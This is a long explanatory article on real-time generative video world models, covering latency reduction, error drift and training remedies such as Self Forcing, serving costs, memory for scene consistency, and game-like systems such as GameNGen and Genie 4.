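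The loss in quality can be modest. *World-T3* (2026) describes a world model distilled from 50 steps to 4. Its score on VBench, an automatic rating of generated video out of 100, fell from 75.15 to 74.52, and a measure of short-term consistency fell from 0.944 to 0.926. The distilled model runs at 20.6 frames a second at 1280 by 704 pixels on one B200. But when Chou and colleagues tried a single step with Causal Forcing++, the picture became clearly worse and latency fell by only 15%.

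### Lighter decoders

The latency barely moved because denoising was no longer the main source of delay. Chou and colleagues timed every stage of Causal Forcing++ on one B200, then replaced or sped up each one. The times below are for one latent frame, which the decoder turns into four video frames.

| Stage | Causal Forcing++ | FastFrames |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the cache | 42 ms | 2 ms |
| Two denoising passes | 83 ms | 33 ms |
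| Decoding to pixels | 147 ms | 1 ms |
| Total | 272 ms | 36 ms |

The original decoder has only 73 million parameters, compared with 1.3 billion in the transformer, but it applies three-dimensional convolutions at full resolution, at about 1.6 million positions for four frames. The replacement has nearly as many parameters as the original but works on the transformer's coarse grid of 30 by 52 tokens until a final layer turns each token into a block of pixels. A small network learns to correct the noisy keys and values for the cache, so the extra transformer pass is no longer needed.

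The new and original decoders had the same VBench scores, within the margin of error. The original scored better on some other measures, including one trained on human preferences. Engineers also have to train the new decoder separately for every model.

The 36 ms is the total time for the stages, so it applies to an input that arrives just as the model starts a chunk. If the chunk's four frames play at 24 frames a second, a key pressed just after the chunk starts can wait up to another 167 ms.

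Chou and colleagues also applied their changes to LingBot, an open world model in which the user steers the camera. Its latency dropped from 842 ms on two B200 GPUs to 52 ms on eight. In a blind test, people had 30 seconds with each version to steer the camera until the picture matched a target image. They found the faster version more responsive in 72% of trials and the original in 9%, but they got about equally close to the target with both.

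### Why small errors grow

The simplest way to train a causal model is *teacher forcing*, in which the model learns to denoise each chunk given the real frames before it. In a rollout, the model builds on its own frames instead, which have small flaws absent from the training data, such as slightly too much contrast. This mismatch, called *exposure bias*, contributes to drift, and the colours eventually become garish or the edges unnaturally sharp.

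A standard bound describes how fast such errors can grow. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states (the *Lipschitz constant*). Then

e_{k+1} ≤ L · e_k + ε

The first term is the old error, stretched, and the second is the new one. Starting from the correct state and applying this H times gives

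e_H ≤ ε · (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply H · ε when L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for models that output probabilities.

Suppose ε is 0.01, which could mean an error of one centimetre in the position of a cup, with distances in metres. If each step is one latent frame at 24 frames a second, the bound allows these errors:

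| L | After 10 steps (1.7 seconds) | After 60 steps (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

A difference of a few per cent in L hardly matters over ten steps, but over sixty it determines whether the cup is still on the table or could be anywhere in the room.

Values around 1.05 occur in practice. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, trained small models of systems much simpler than a kitchen and measured how far pairs of latent codes moved apart over 20 steps. For a motor-driven pendulum, the 95th-percentile pair ended up 2.5 times as far apart as it began, or about 1.05 times per step. Training on predictions up to 20 steps ahead reduced this to 1.7 times, or about 1.03 per step, but never below 1.

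The bound rests on several assumptions, and video generators strain most of them.

- The one-step error must stay below ε in every state the rollout reaches, including the odd ones that the model produced itself. Engineers usually measure one-step error on real recordings, which contain no such states.
- One value of L has to cover every situation. When a cup stands at the very edge of a table, a millimetre decides whether it falls, so L becomes enormous and the bound is useless.
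- The actions are fixed in advance. A player reacts to the drifting picture, which can make matters better or worse, and a robot can replace the predictions with real camera frames and so reset the error.
- The errors all push in the same direction. In reality some cancel out, so the true error may be far below the bound.

The bound also measures distance from what would truly have happened, not how good the picture looks. A generated street can depart from the real one within seconds and still look convincing. That is acceptable in a game but not in a test of a delivery robot on a particular street.

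### Diffusion Forcing and Self Forcing

Both of the best-known remedies change the history that the model receives in training. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) gives each frame its own random noise level, whereas an ordinary generator uses one level for the whole clip. The model therefore learns to continue from histories that mix clean frames, noisy frames and pure noise. In use, the program treats the model's own earlier frames as slightly noisy, so the model relies more on their broad content and less on the fine detail, where the small errors are.

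The researchers tested this on video of Minecraft and of walks through DMLab, a set of 3D mazes. Rollouts stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of the training clips, while rollouts from the same network trained with teacher forcing soon broke down. The researchers judged stability by looking at the videos and used a small recurrent network, so the test showed that the idea works but not whether it works at scale.

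Huang and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of Texas at Austin, argue that added noise poorly imitates the mistakes a generator makes. Noise in the history also removes information that the model needs to keep the scene consistent, and it complicates the cache. In their method, Self Forcing, the model generates each training clip from its own output, chunk by chunk and with the cache running, as it will in use.

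This rules out the usual loss, which compares generated video with a real clip frame by frame, because the generated video no longer follows any real clip after the first chunk. The researchers instead apply distribution matching to the whole generated clip, so the model is now penalized for a flaw in the second chunk that spoils the sixth. To save memory, they use four denoising steps and compute gradients through only one step per chunk. Training took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s because it started from a pretrained generator.

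The clearest evidence comes from shrinking the chunks from three latent frames to one, which triples the number of times the model builds on its own output. The VBench score fell from 82.3 to 78.1 with teacher forcing and from 82.8 to 80.6 with Diffusion Forcing, but stayed at 84.3 with Self Forcing. All three versions used four steps and the same distribution-matching loss, so the history they received in training is the likely reason for the gap.

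Self Forcing does not fully remove drift. Huang and colleagues trained on five-second clips and found that quality still declines in much longer ones. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring appear even when the history used in training matches the history in use, so a mismatch between the two cannot be the only cause. Wang and colleagues still consider conventional simulators better at long, reproducible rollouts.

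### Real-time systems in 2026

Developers now commonly combine all of these methods. Matrix-Game 4.0, which the Chinese company Skywork AI released in October with code and weights, is a well-documented example. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 4.0*, started from a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 and trained it first with teacher forcing, then with consistency distillation, and finally with distribution matching on its own rollouts. The rollouts last up to 121 latent frames, or 20 seconds at 24 frames a second. The loss covers only the last 21 latent frames, so the model has to produce good video after its errors have had time to build up.

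With four denoising steps and the original decoder, the causal model ran at 4.5 frames a second on an RTX 5090 and took 1,110 ms to respond to a key press. A lighter decoder, 8-bit weights and fewer separate instructions to the GPU raised the speed to 24 frames a second. Cutting the denoising steps from four to one then only doubled the speed, to 51 frames a second, and further tuning brought it to 83 frames a second with a 112 ms delay. Most of the later drop in delay came from one change, which raised the speed from 58 to 66 frames a second and cut the delay from 367 to 121 ms. The game was running at 60 frames a second, so frames probably stopped queuing once the model exceeded that speed.

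| System | Resolution | Hardware | Speed | Latency | Length of published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 864 × 480 | One RTX 5090 | 83 frames a second with one step, 57 with two | 112 ms | 40 seconds |
| FastFrames, 1.3 billion parameters | 832 × 480 | One B200 | Four frames every 36 ms | 36 ms | 5 seconds |
| LingBot with the FastFrames changes | 832 × 480 | Eight B200s | One chunk every 52 ms | 52 ms | 30 seconds of live steering |

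The figures for Matrix-Game 4.0 come from an easier task than the others. An ordinary game engine keeps track of the world and supplies a rough block image for every frame, and the video model only adds the detailed appearance. The block images correct the layout at every frame, which probably explains much of the stability over 40 seconds and may also be why a single denoising step is enough. The 40-second tests used two denoising steps, and the evidence for stability is a visual check of rollouts from three games, with a separate model trained for each.

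None of the three systems generates video with a vertical resolution above 480 lines. World-T3 reaches 704 lines, but it runs on a data-centre GPU at slightly under film's 24 frames per second.

### What a session costs

A GPU running a chatbot can serve many people at once, because each of them spends most of the time reading or typing. A world model has to produce frames continuously for as long as someone is using it. Li and Chen found that the cache for a Matrix-Game 2.0 session takes up 5.3 gigabytes, so an RTX 5090 has enough memory for four or five sessions. But the card spends 376 of every 400 ms computing chunks of frames for the first user, which leaves too little time to serve a second.

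The session is also hard to move to another machine. About three quarters of the cache data that must be moved changes with every chunk, and rebuilding it from the prompt takes long enough for the user to notice. Ten thousand simultaneous users therefore need about ten thousand GPUs. World Labs dedicates one H100 to each live stream, according to Li and Chen. The fastest systems need more GPUs per user. LingBot used eight B200s to reach 52 ms for a single user.

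Decart, the company behind the Minecraft-like game Oasis, charges $0.02 per simulated second for a later model, or $72 an hour. Odyssey, another developer, says the infrastructure for its own model costs $1 to $2 per user-hour. These figures don't show which model is more efficient, because the first is a selling price and the second is a running cost. Some companies ration access by limiting session length. Google limits Project Genie sessions to 60 seconds, and Oasis drew a million users in its first three days with a five-minute limit.

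Users can share GPUs when some of them pause. *TurboServe* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) batches several sessions on one GPU, moves idle ones to ordinary memory, shifts busy ones between machines, and rents more or fewer GPUs as demand changes. In tests that replayed usage records from Shengshu Technology, a Chinese video-generation company whose users steer live video with prompts, it cut GPU costs by 37% and the worst delay per chunk by 38% on average compared with simpler set-ups. In an early test on eight H100s, the slowest chunk took 0.71 seconds with the company's existing software. Delays of this size suit someone typing a new prompt, but a player holding down a key would notice them, and players seldom pause for long.

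Other companies sell computing. Reactor, a San Francisco start-up founded by two former Apple engineers, develops software that makes world models run faster and rents out GPUs to run them. Shao (2026) reported in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* that the company has raised $74 million, including money from NVIDIA's venture arm. Film studios and streaming services already have projects on the platform, but the company considers robots a major market. Its chief executive, Alberto Taiuti, argues that a robot connected to the cloud can use a large model without carrying the hardware, and that the operator can upgrade the computers without touching the robots. The connection delays every response, which matters little for a test in a generated warehouse but a great deal for a gripper about to close on a cup.

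## Keeping a generated place the same over time

A simple test of a generated place is to look at a table, turn away, turn back, and check that the same things are on it. A physics engine passes because it keeps the table in memory. A video model has to draw the table again, and if its input doesn't specify that there was a red mug on it, the model may draw a blue one, or none. Even Google's Genie 4, which came out in October 2026, has this problem. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in it can drift over time.

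Keeping a generated place the same involves three demands that people often confuse. The place should keep the same *look*, with the same objects, colours and materials. It should keep the same *geometry*, so that a user who walks round the table finds the lamp on the other side of the mug, at the right distance. It should also keep the same *facts*, so that a door someone opened is still open after being out of view for a while. A model that shows the room exactly as it was before the door opened meets the first two demands but fails the third.

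*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures appearance and geometry in eight models. It uses 600 camera paths recorded through 33 motionless scenes in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. Some paths return to an earlier view, while others end at a new view of things the camera has already seen, for instance when it moves forward and looks back.

In the controlled version of the test, each model receives the recorded video of the path so far and generates only the final turn, so all models start from the same correct history. In the full version, which uses 60 separate cases, the model generates the whole walk from one image. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model, then compares the starting view with the view on return and gives scores from 0 to 1. The table below shows the results for geometry. Depth error is the relative difference between depth maps estimated from the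 generated and true images, so lower is better.

| Model | Memory | Depth error, controlled: seen view / new view | Geometry mark, full walk: seen view / new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | Old frames fetched by camera position | 0.21 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | Old frames fetched by camera position | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.37 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | Old image patches fetched by geometry | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.13 |
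| LingBot-World v2 | Managed KV cache | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| SANA-WM | Running state plus attention | 0.36 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | Start of the video plus a sliding window | 0.45 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.07 |
| Genie 3 | Closed model | Not tested | 0.82 / 0.52 |

New views were harder than seen ones, even when the researchers scored both kinds of return by the same rule. Genie 3 scored highest throughout, including 0.95 for showing the same scene on return to a seen view, but it too sometimes switched to a different scene.

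### A longer context

The most direct way to keep a generated place the same is to let the model attend to more of the past. A generator that keeps only five seconds of video in its KV cache has no record of a table that left the picture ten seconds ago. But a longer window needs more memory and computation. With Wan2.1, a minute of video would fill about 374,000 cache slots in every layer, eleven times as many as five seconds, and each new frame would have to attend to all of them.

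Developers therefore compress the past or keep only parts of it. Zing-World 0.5 permanently keeps the cache entries from the start of the video and slides a window over the rest. SANA-WM combines earlier frames into a running state.

LingBot-World v2, SANA-WM and Zing-World 0.5 had the largest depth errors on both kinds of return, and in the full walk their geometry scores on returning to a view already seen were below 0.2. The six open models differ in many ways besides memory, so the table can't isolate memory's effect. In the controlled test, Zing-World 0.5 even scored slightly higher than Matrix-Game 3.5 on whether the right objects came back. A window of recent frames is useful for anything that is moving because it contains the latest state, but it fails on anything that has been out of view for longer than the window lasts.

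### Fetching old frames by camera position

A program can instead store every frame outside the model, along with the camera's position and direction. When the user turns back to the table, the program compares the requested camera pose with the stored ones and puts the frames with overlapping views in the context. The context stays the same size however long the session lasts.

When given a correct history, HY-WorldPlay had the best average on five of the six measures for previously seen views. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the smallest depth error for new views, but its geometry score for those views fell to 0.13 when it had to generate the whole walk. Si and colleagues suggest that errors in following the path and declining picture quality can hide a memory design's strengths. A memory that stores generated frames also keeps the mistakes in them.

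A deeper problem with retrieval is that a stored picture of a place may no longer be true. *Old Is Not False* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated room. An agent sees an empty side table from the doorway, puts a pillow on it and looks again from the doorway. It then picks the pillow up from across the room and comes back. The memory now holds an old frame that correctly shows an empty table and newer frames that wrongly show a pillow on it.

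The researchers wanted to know which view a generator copies, so they kept the stored frames, the weights and the noise fixed and changed only the time stamps. FAR, a video model with a bank of stored frames, drew the current state in 51% of 1,478 test steps and an outdated one in 12%. When they reversed the time stamps, it drew the current state in 7% and an outdated one in 58%. So the generator treats the newest stamp as the truth, though not absolutely. The paper models the probability that it copies a stored view o as

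P(o) = h(o) · e^(β·τ(o)) / ( Σ h(o′) · e^(β·τ(o′)) + h₀ · e^(β·τ_q) )

Here τ(o) is the time stamp of the view o, h(o) is a weight for its camera position and content, and β sets how strongly the generator favours recent views. The sum runs over all stored views of the same spot. The last term represents the generator's prediction at the present time τ_q without any stored view of the spot.

If β is 0.1 per second and the weights h are equal, the 10-second-old frame with the pillow counts about 7 times (e²) as much as the 30-second-old frame with the empty table.

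Many published memory systems delete an old view once a newer one contradicts it, which in this case destroys the only picture of the empty table. The researchers' method, ReDate, keeps every frame and uses a log of the agent's actions to change the timestamps. If an action has returned the table to an earlier state, the old frame gets a new timestamp, 2 seconds after that action. The image tokens that show the pillow get a timestamp 2 seconds before the oldest frame in the context. If the agent picked up the pillow 7 seconds ago, the frame of the empty table counts as 5 seconds old and the pillow tokens as 32, and the odds become about 15 to 1 in favor of the empty table.

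After an undone action of this kind, ReDate raised the share of FAR's steps that showed the current state from 0.36 to 0.62 without retraining. HY-WorldPlay's share rose from 0.003 to 0.19, which is still poor. People often undo their actions in real homes. In unscripted kitchen videos, they closed more than half of the cupboards, drawers and fridges they had opened, usually within half a minute.

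The paper also proves that without a view taken after a change, no method can tell from stored frames alone whether the change happened. The frames from the doorway are the same whether the agent later picks up the pillow across the room or leaves it there, so any rule that uses only those frames gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. ReDate avoids this problem by reading the log, but the log records only the agent's actions, so it would not show that a cat had knocked the pillow off.

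### Storing the place in three dimensions

A stored frame shows a table from one position, while a 3D representation records where the table's surfaces are, so a program can compute the view from anywhere.

*Gaussian splats* are the most widely used representation of this kind in the systems described here. Each splat is a soft, translucent blob with a position, a size and orientation along three axes, a colour and an opacity. To draw an image, the computer projects the blobs onto the screen, sorts them from near to far, and blends them at every pixel:

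C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · ∏_{j<i} (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob from the front and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, which fades with distance from the blob's centre. If a red blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel is 0.6 red and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 blue, and whatever lies behind supplies the remaining 0.2. This takes so little computation that an ordinary device can do it at high frame rates. Because the blobs stay where they are, the table passes the turn-away test. Marble, which World Labs (2025) opened to the public in November 2025, exports its worlds in this form and lets users edit, expand and combine them.

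A plain splat scene is frozen, though, and covers only what its maker captured or generated. Many video models therefore use 3D as a guide for the generator and not as the final picture. The program estimates a depth d for each pixel u of a past frame and computes the point in space that it shows:

X = R · (d · K⁻¹ · u) + c

K describes the lens, R the camera's direction and c its position, and u is written as (column, row, 1). Projecting the stored points into the new camera gives a rough picture, which the generator completes. An error in d can't be seen from the original viewpoint but appears as a sideways shift once the camera moves round the object.

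Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 video generators on 9,600 videos in which something happens while the camera is turned away. In one scene, a cat on the bedroom floor should jump onto the bed. Gen3C, a generator with such a cache of points, brought the object back into view clearly enough to judge in 73% of its clips, the highest rate of any model. Generators given only a written instruction did so in 1% to 13%, mostly because they kept the object in view instead of turning the camera away.

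The researchers scored the state of the returned object separately, by asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about it and averaging the probabilities of the correct answers, so a score of 0.5 means that the answers lean neither way. Gen3C scored 0.71 when the event moved the object elsewhere but only 0.56 when the event changed it in place, for example by folding or tipping it. That gap was the largest among the models they compared, which makes sense because a record of where surfaces were cannot contain a change that happened later.

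The other generators also tended to resume a scene from the moment the camera left it. One generator scored 0.66 for the returned state with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion, so a bigger model did not help. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) found similar limits with pouring water and melting ice when the camera turned away, an obstacle blocked the view or the light went off. Liu and colleagues note that even models with moving objects commonly change only what is in view.

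*World Observer* (2026) proposes generating a panoramic video alongside the user's view, so that events behind the user continue in the panorama. The paper also notes that, in tests of this kind, a vision-language model can judge whether a returning object looks natural but not whether it is in the right place. Lu and colleagues calibrated their scores against 2,547 human verdicts, which helps more with judging naturalness than with judging position.

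### Atlas and Frameboy

World Labs' Atlas uses a *spatial context* as its basic record of a place, rather than points or splats. The context is a set of images, each stored with the camera's position and direction. Atlas is a transformer that denoises one image at a time. Each new image depends on the requested camera pose and all the images in the context, including both photographs and images Atlas generated earlier.

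A user can place two unrelated pictures at different points in space and have Atlas generate the doorways and corridors between them. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video along a path the user designs.

According to World Labs' December technical report, Atlas has 14 billion parameters and was trained on contexts of up to 128 views at 1280 by 720 pixels. Images can also carry time stamps, so a set of them can describe a scene that changes. A single photograph doesn't determine the scale of a scene, since a doll's house and a real house can look the same, and Atlas resolves this with what the company calls scale anchors. World Labs trained Atlas almost entirely on ordinary images and video, then trained it further on a smaller set of depth data to produce a version that also outputs depth maps and Gaussian splats.

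World Labs argues that reconstructing a real place and inventing a new one are the same task with different amounts of input. In the company's September demonstration, Atlas generated an aerial view of a property from one ground-level photo of a garden. It got the garden right and invented the rest. With a second photo, of the cottage next door, it also placed the cottage correctly, and with a third, of the main house, the whole scene was accurate. Two or three photos are typically enough for a faithful result, and Atlas can use more than a hundred.

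The company measured Atlas's 3D accuracy on seven public benchmarks. Each model received images with known camera poses and predicted a 3D point for every pixel. Atlas's average error was 2.5% of the true distance, against 2.9% for the best of five specialist reconstruction models, although one specialist did better on one benchmark. Atlas's error on driving scenes was 6%. An error of 2.5% puts a wall four metres away about ten centimetres off, which is accurate enough for planning a film shot but too coarse for a robot hand unless further measurements correct it.

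In comparisons of how well each model followed a camera path, human raters also preferred Atlas to five video generators 75% to 94% of the time. The test favored Atlas, because it received the exact path as numbers while the others received a description in words.

When a workflow needs explicit 3D, Atlas generates extra views, estimates their depth, and converts the result to splats that run on the user's own device. World Labs also uses Atlas to build simulated scenes for robots.

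The original Atlas made users wait tens of seconds or even minutes. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), released in November, runs a faster variant of the model on cloud GPUs and streams up to 15 frames a second to a web browser while the user steers the camera. To prepare a scene from one picture, Atlas generates a set of views of the surroundings and adds them to the spatial context before the walk begins. The model can then use the same fixed views to generate each new frame, which should limit the drift that comes from building only on recent output. RTFM, a smaller forerunner that World Labs released in 2025, mainly filled in between existing views.

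World Labs, now part of AMD, says Frameboy is still expensive compared with drawing a scene on the user's own device. This is because Frameboy has no fixed 3D model, so a large network has to produce every frame.

The spatial context is designed to keep a place's appearance and geometry the same. World Labs says a scene stays consistent however often the user changes the path, but Si and colleagues did not include Atlas in their test, so no score on a common scale supports this claim. Atlas is further from preserving facts, such as whether a door is open. It accepts text, images, depth, camera poses and times, but no command for opening a door. A user can add a photograph of the open door to the context, but then the user, rather than Atlas, is keeping track of whether the door is open.

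### Letting a program hold the facts

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, make the case for handing that job to ordinary software. In their system, a conventional program maintains the state and applies the rules, and a video model only draws the result. One step of the loop runs

s_t → s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t) → M_{t+1} = P(s_{t+1}, C_{t+1}) → I_{t+1} = G(M_{t+1}, …)

The engine F applies the player's action a_t to the state s_t. The compiler P projects the new state into the requested camera C_{t+1} as a set of control maps M_{t+1}. The generator G turns these maps, together with earlier frames, into the picture I_{t+1}. F is ordinary code with no learned parts, so the engine can't lose the record that a character is dead.

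The user starts with an image and a plain-language description. A 3D detector finds the people and objects in the image, and a coding agent writes a program that gives them health, allegiances and rules, such as how much damage a shot does. The state also includes things no camera would show, such as what a character is carrying.

The main design choice was to have the program track only an oriented box for each object, with a position, a size and a direction. More detailed geometry would give more control, but the program would have to supply every detail while the game runs. To make a character fall over, for example, it would need the path of each limb. With boxes, it only has to change the character's box, and the video model fills in the rest because it has learned from footage how people fall.

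For each box, the compiler colours its area of the screen with codes for the object's identity, category and direction of motion. The direction code is based on the object's movement in the world, not on the screen, so a parked car keeps the code for "static" when the camera swings past it. The researchers attached a new control network to LingBot-World, froze the original weights, and trained the new network on footage from *Cyberpunk 2077*, *Forza Horizon 6* and *Grand Theft Auto V*. Other software had labelled the footage automatically.

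The system was tested on 50 short combat scenes. A vision-language model counted the living characters in 400 frames and checked whether 50 deaths had appeared on screen.

| System | Frames with the right number of living characters | Deaths visible on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable World Model | 94% | 98% |
| LingBot-World v2 | 41% | 8% |
| YUME | 32% | 58% |

Picture quality was about the same as LingBot-World v2's (67.6 against 67.5 on an automatic scale), so the extra control did not visibly reduce it. In one example, the camera turned around and showed three characters whom the program had placed behind it at the start.

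The comparison favours the new system, because the other two cannot take a list of characters as input and were given each event as a new text prompt. The test for deaths is also lenient, since it counts a success if any dead character appears in any of three frames. So the experiment shows that boxes steer a video model far more reliably than text does. Even with a perfect record in the engine, 6% of the frames had the wrong number of people.

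This approach limits what the video model can invent, because the program tracks only things that have a box and a rule. If the model draws a cup that has no box, the engine has no record of it, and a box can't represent spilled coffee at all. Some related systems also train a network to predict the state variables, so people don't have to write rules, but a wrong prediction can then corrupt every later update.

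| Method | Look | Geometry | Facts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Good within the window | Loose | Recent events only | Anything older than the window |
| Retrieval by camera position | Good for views already seen | Weaker from new positions | Only with a log of actions | Changes that nobody logged |
| Points or splats | Good | Good | Only facts that never change | Movement |
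| Atlas's spatial context | Good | Error of a few per cent | No way to act on the scene | Cheap drawing, unless exported as splats |
| Program plus video model | Good | Good for objects with boxes | Good for whatever has a rule | Invention beyond the rules |

Huang and colleagues combine these methods. Their video model receives recent frames in fine detail, older frames more coarsely, and the first image as a permanent anchor. It also receives past frames projected into the new view using estimated depth. The street in the background comes from the stored frames, so the program has to track only the characters and vehicles. The longest sequence they show lasts 897 frames, with more and more characters entering the scene.

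## Generated worlds as games

A game engine runs a loop many times a second, updating the game's state from the player's input and then drawing the result. Huang and colleagues used a network only for the drawing. A more radical design replaces the whole loop with a single network that produces each new picture from earlier pictures and key presses, and no separate program tracks the game's state. In 2024 researchers from Google and Tel Aviv University did this with Doom, a shooter from 1993.

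### Doom without the program

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, called their system GameNGen, pronounced "game engine". It had predecessors. A survey, *World Models* (2026), places it after GameGAN, which imitated Doom and Pac-Man with an older kind of image generator, and DIAMOND, which applied diffusion to Atari games. (Diffusion is a close relative of flow matching.)

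The researchers could not collect human play on the scale they needed, so they trained an automated player with reinforcement learning. They designed the reward to encourage varied, roughly human play more than high scores. They recorded the player throughout its training, starting when it still pressed buttons at random, and used 70 million examples from those recordings.

They then took Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image generator, and replaced its text input with codes for key presses. The model also received the latents of the last 64 frames and learned to remove the noise from the next one. At first, the quality of its generated frames deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. The researchers fixed this by adding varying amounts of noise to the past frames during training and giving the model the noise level, a method similar to Diffusion Forcing. They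 also retrained the decoder, because the original distorted small details such as the status bar.

On a TPU, Google's own AI chip, each denoising step took 10 ms and decoding took another 10 ms. With four steps and one decode, each frame took 50 ms, so the model ran at 20 frames a second at 320 by 240 pixels. Using more than four steps did not improve the picture. When given real game history, the model predicted the next frame at a PSNR of 29.4 dB, about the quality of a heavily compressed JPEG.

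Ten people watched short clips of GameNGen beside clips of the real game and tried to pick the real one. They chose correctly 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. With three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they scored 50%. That figure comes from 150 comparisons, so chance alone could shift it by about eight points either way. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often tell the generated game from the real one within seconds. The test is also lenient, because a three-second clip can't show whether an enemy killed a minute earlier is still dead.

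GameNGen takes only the last 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds of play, as input, yet it kept track of health and ammunition for minutes. Doom displays both numbers on the screen, so the model can copy them from one frame to the next. It could also work out the player's location from the view, and guess from the ammunition count whether the enemies in an area were already dead. Increasing the history from 2 frames to 64 improved the average prediction only slightly, raising PSNR from 22.03 to 22.36 dB. Such an average is a poor measure of performance in the rare moments when something older matters, and the researchers found it easy to create such moments.

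Some of GameNGen's guesses were wrong. If a player kept shooting at nothing, it might produce an enemy, because the automated player had usually fired when enemies were present. A key press could therefore change the model's estimate of the present state as well as the next state, whereas in a real game it changes only the next one. *World Models* describes both consistent enemies and correct ammunition counts as abilities that emerge from footage without supervision on the rules. That claim is easier to accept for ammunition than for enemies, since firing could make an enemy appear.

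The training footage also limited where a player could go. The researchers trained a second version of GameNGen on random play and tested both versions on recordings of people. After three seconds of rollout, the version trained on the automated player's footage reached a PSNR of 19.02 dB, compared with 16.84 dB for the version trained on random play. The gap was widest at a medium distance from the starting point, probably because random play seldom got that far. Even the automated player left parts of the game unexplored, and GameNGen made mistakes there. Its main limitation was that it could only imitate an existing game.

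### Genie 2, 3 and 4

The Genie models are meant to generate scenes that nobody has built. Genie 1 learned the controls of 2D platform games from unlabelled video. Genie 2, from December 2024, turned a single image into a 3D environment that a user could explore. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, described Genie 2 as effectively a game engine driven entirely by generative AI. He compared it with Decart's Oasis, where players who looked straight up at the sky saw a different world when they looked back down.

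Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 could redraw places that had left the view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute. In most simulations, however, its memory lasted around 10 seconds, according to aggregoctt's *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*. Its resolution was only 360p.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to *Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the model runs at 720p and 24 frames a second and introduces "promptable world events", which let a user change the world by typing. DeepMind told reporters that the model ran for several minutes before visible faults appeared (Engadget, *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*).

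The public first got access to Genie 3 in January 2026, through a web app for US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, then $250 a month. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) explains how the app works. The user describes a place and a character, or uploads a picture. An image generator called Nano Banana Pro draws a preview, which the user can correct, and Genie 3 then generates the way ahead as the user walks, drives or flies. The app initially lacked the typed events, and Google warned that characters could be slow to respond or hard to control. In May, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced access for Ultra subscribers worldwide and worlds that start from Street View images, initially only of places in the United States.

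Genie 4, which Google DeepMind presented on 27 October 2026, adds sound, including speech from characters. A user can type changes while the world runs, such as new weather, a new character or a different camera angle. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini models interpret these prompts in the background and plan events as the world changes. The mechanism is clearest in a robotics demonstration, where Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and its steps reach Genie 4 as captions while the video is running. If ordinary worlds work the same way, a language model plans the events and the video model renders them. Captions constrain the video much less tightly than the boxes in Huang and colleagues' system do.

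Google DeepMind lists these limits:

- The model supports around a minute of continuous interaction.
- Objects and visual details can drift, more noticeably in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a lot.
- Complex interactions among users, several independent agents and a shared environment remain a research problem.
- Legible text often appears only if the user put the words in the opening description.
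- Real places are not perfectly accurate, and neither is the sound.

Google released Genie 4 to Ultra subscribers on 18 November and let subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan join a waiting list (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access a day later through the Gemini API (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). A session lasts at most 120 seconds, and objects and scenery hold together best in the first 45 to 90 seconds, according to Google's documentation (凤凰网 [Phoenix], *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4*, 2026). In the same week, Google extended Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie from one minute to three, which is longer than Genie 4 allows.

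Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press over a fast connection, and one to two seconds to respond to typed text. The key-press delay is at least three times the shortest delay people notice, which is long enough to spoil a shooter but not a game about walking through a garden.

### What Google has not published

Bruce and colleagues explained each component of Genie 1, and Valevski and colleagues did the same for GameNGen. Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 gives no network design, parameter count or account of the training data. Gemini's role is also unclear. The page attributes realistic appearance to Gemini Omni and reasoning to unnamed Gemini models, while gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) identifies Gemini 3.8 Flash as the underlying engine.

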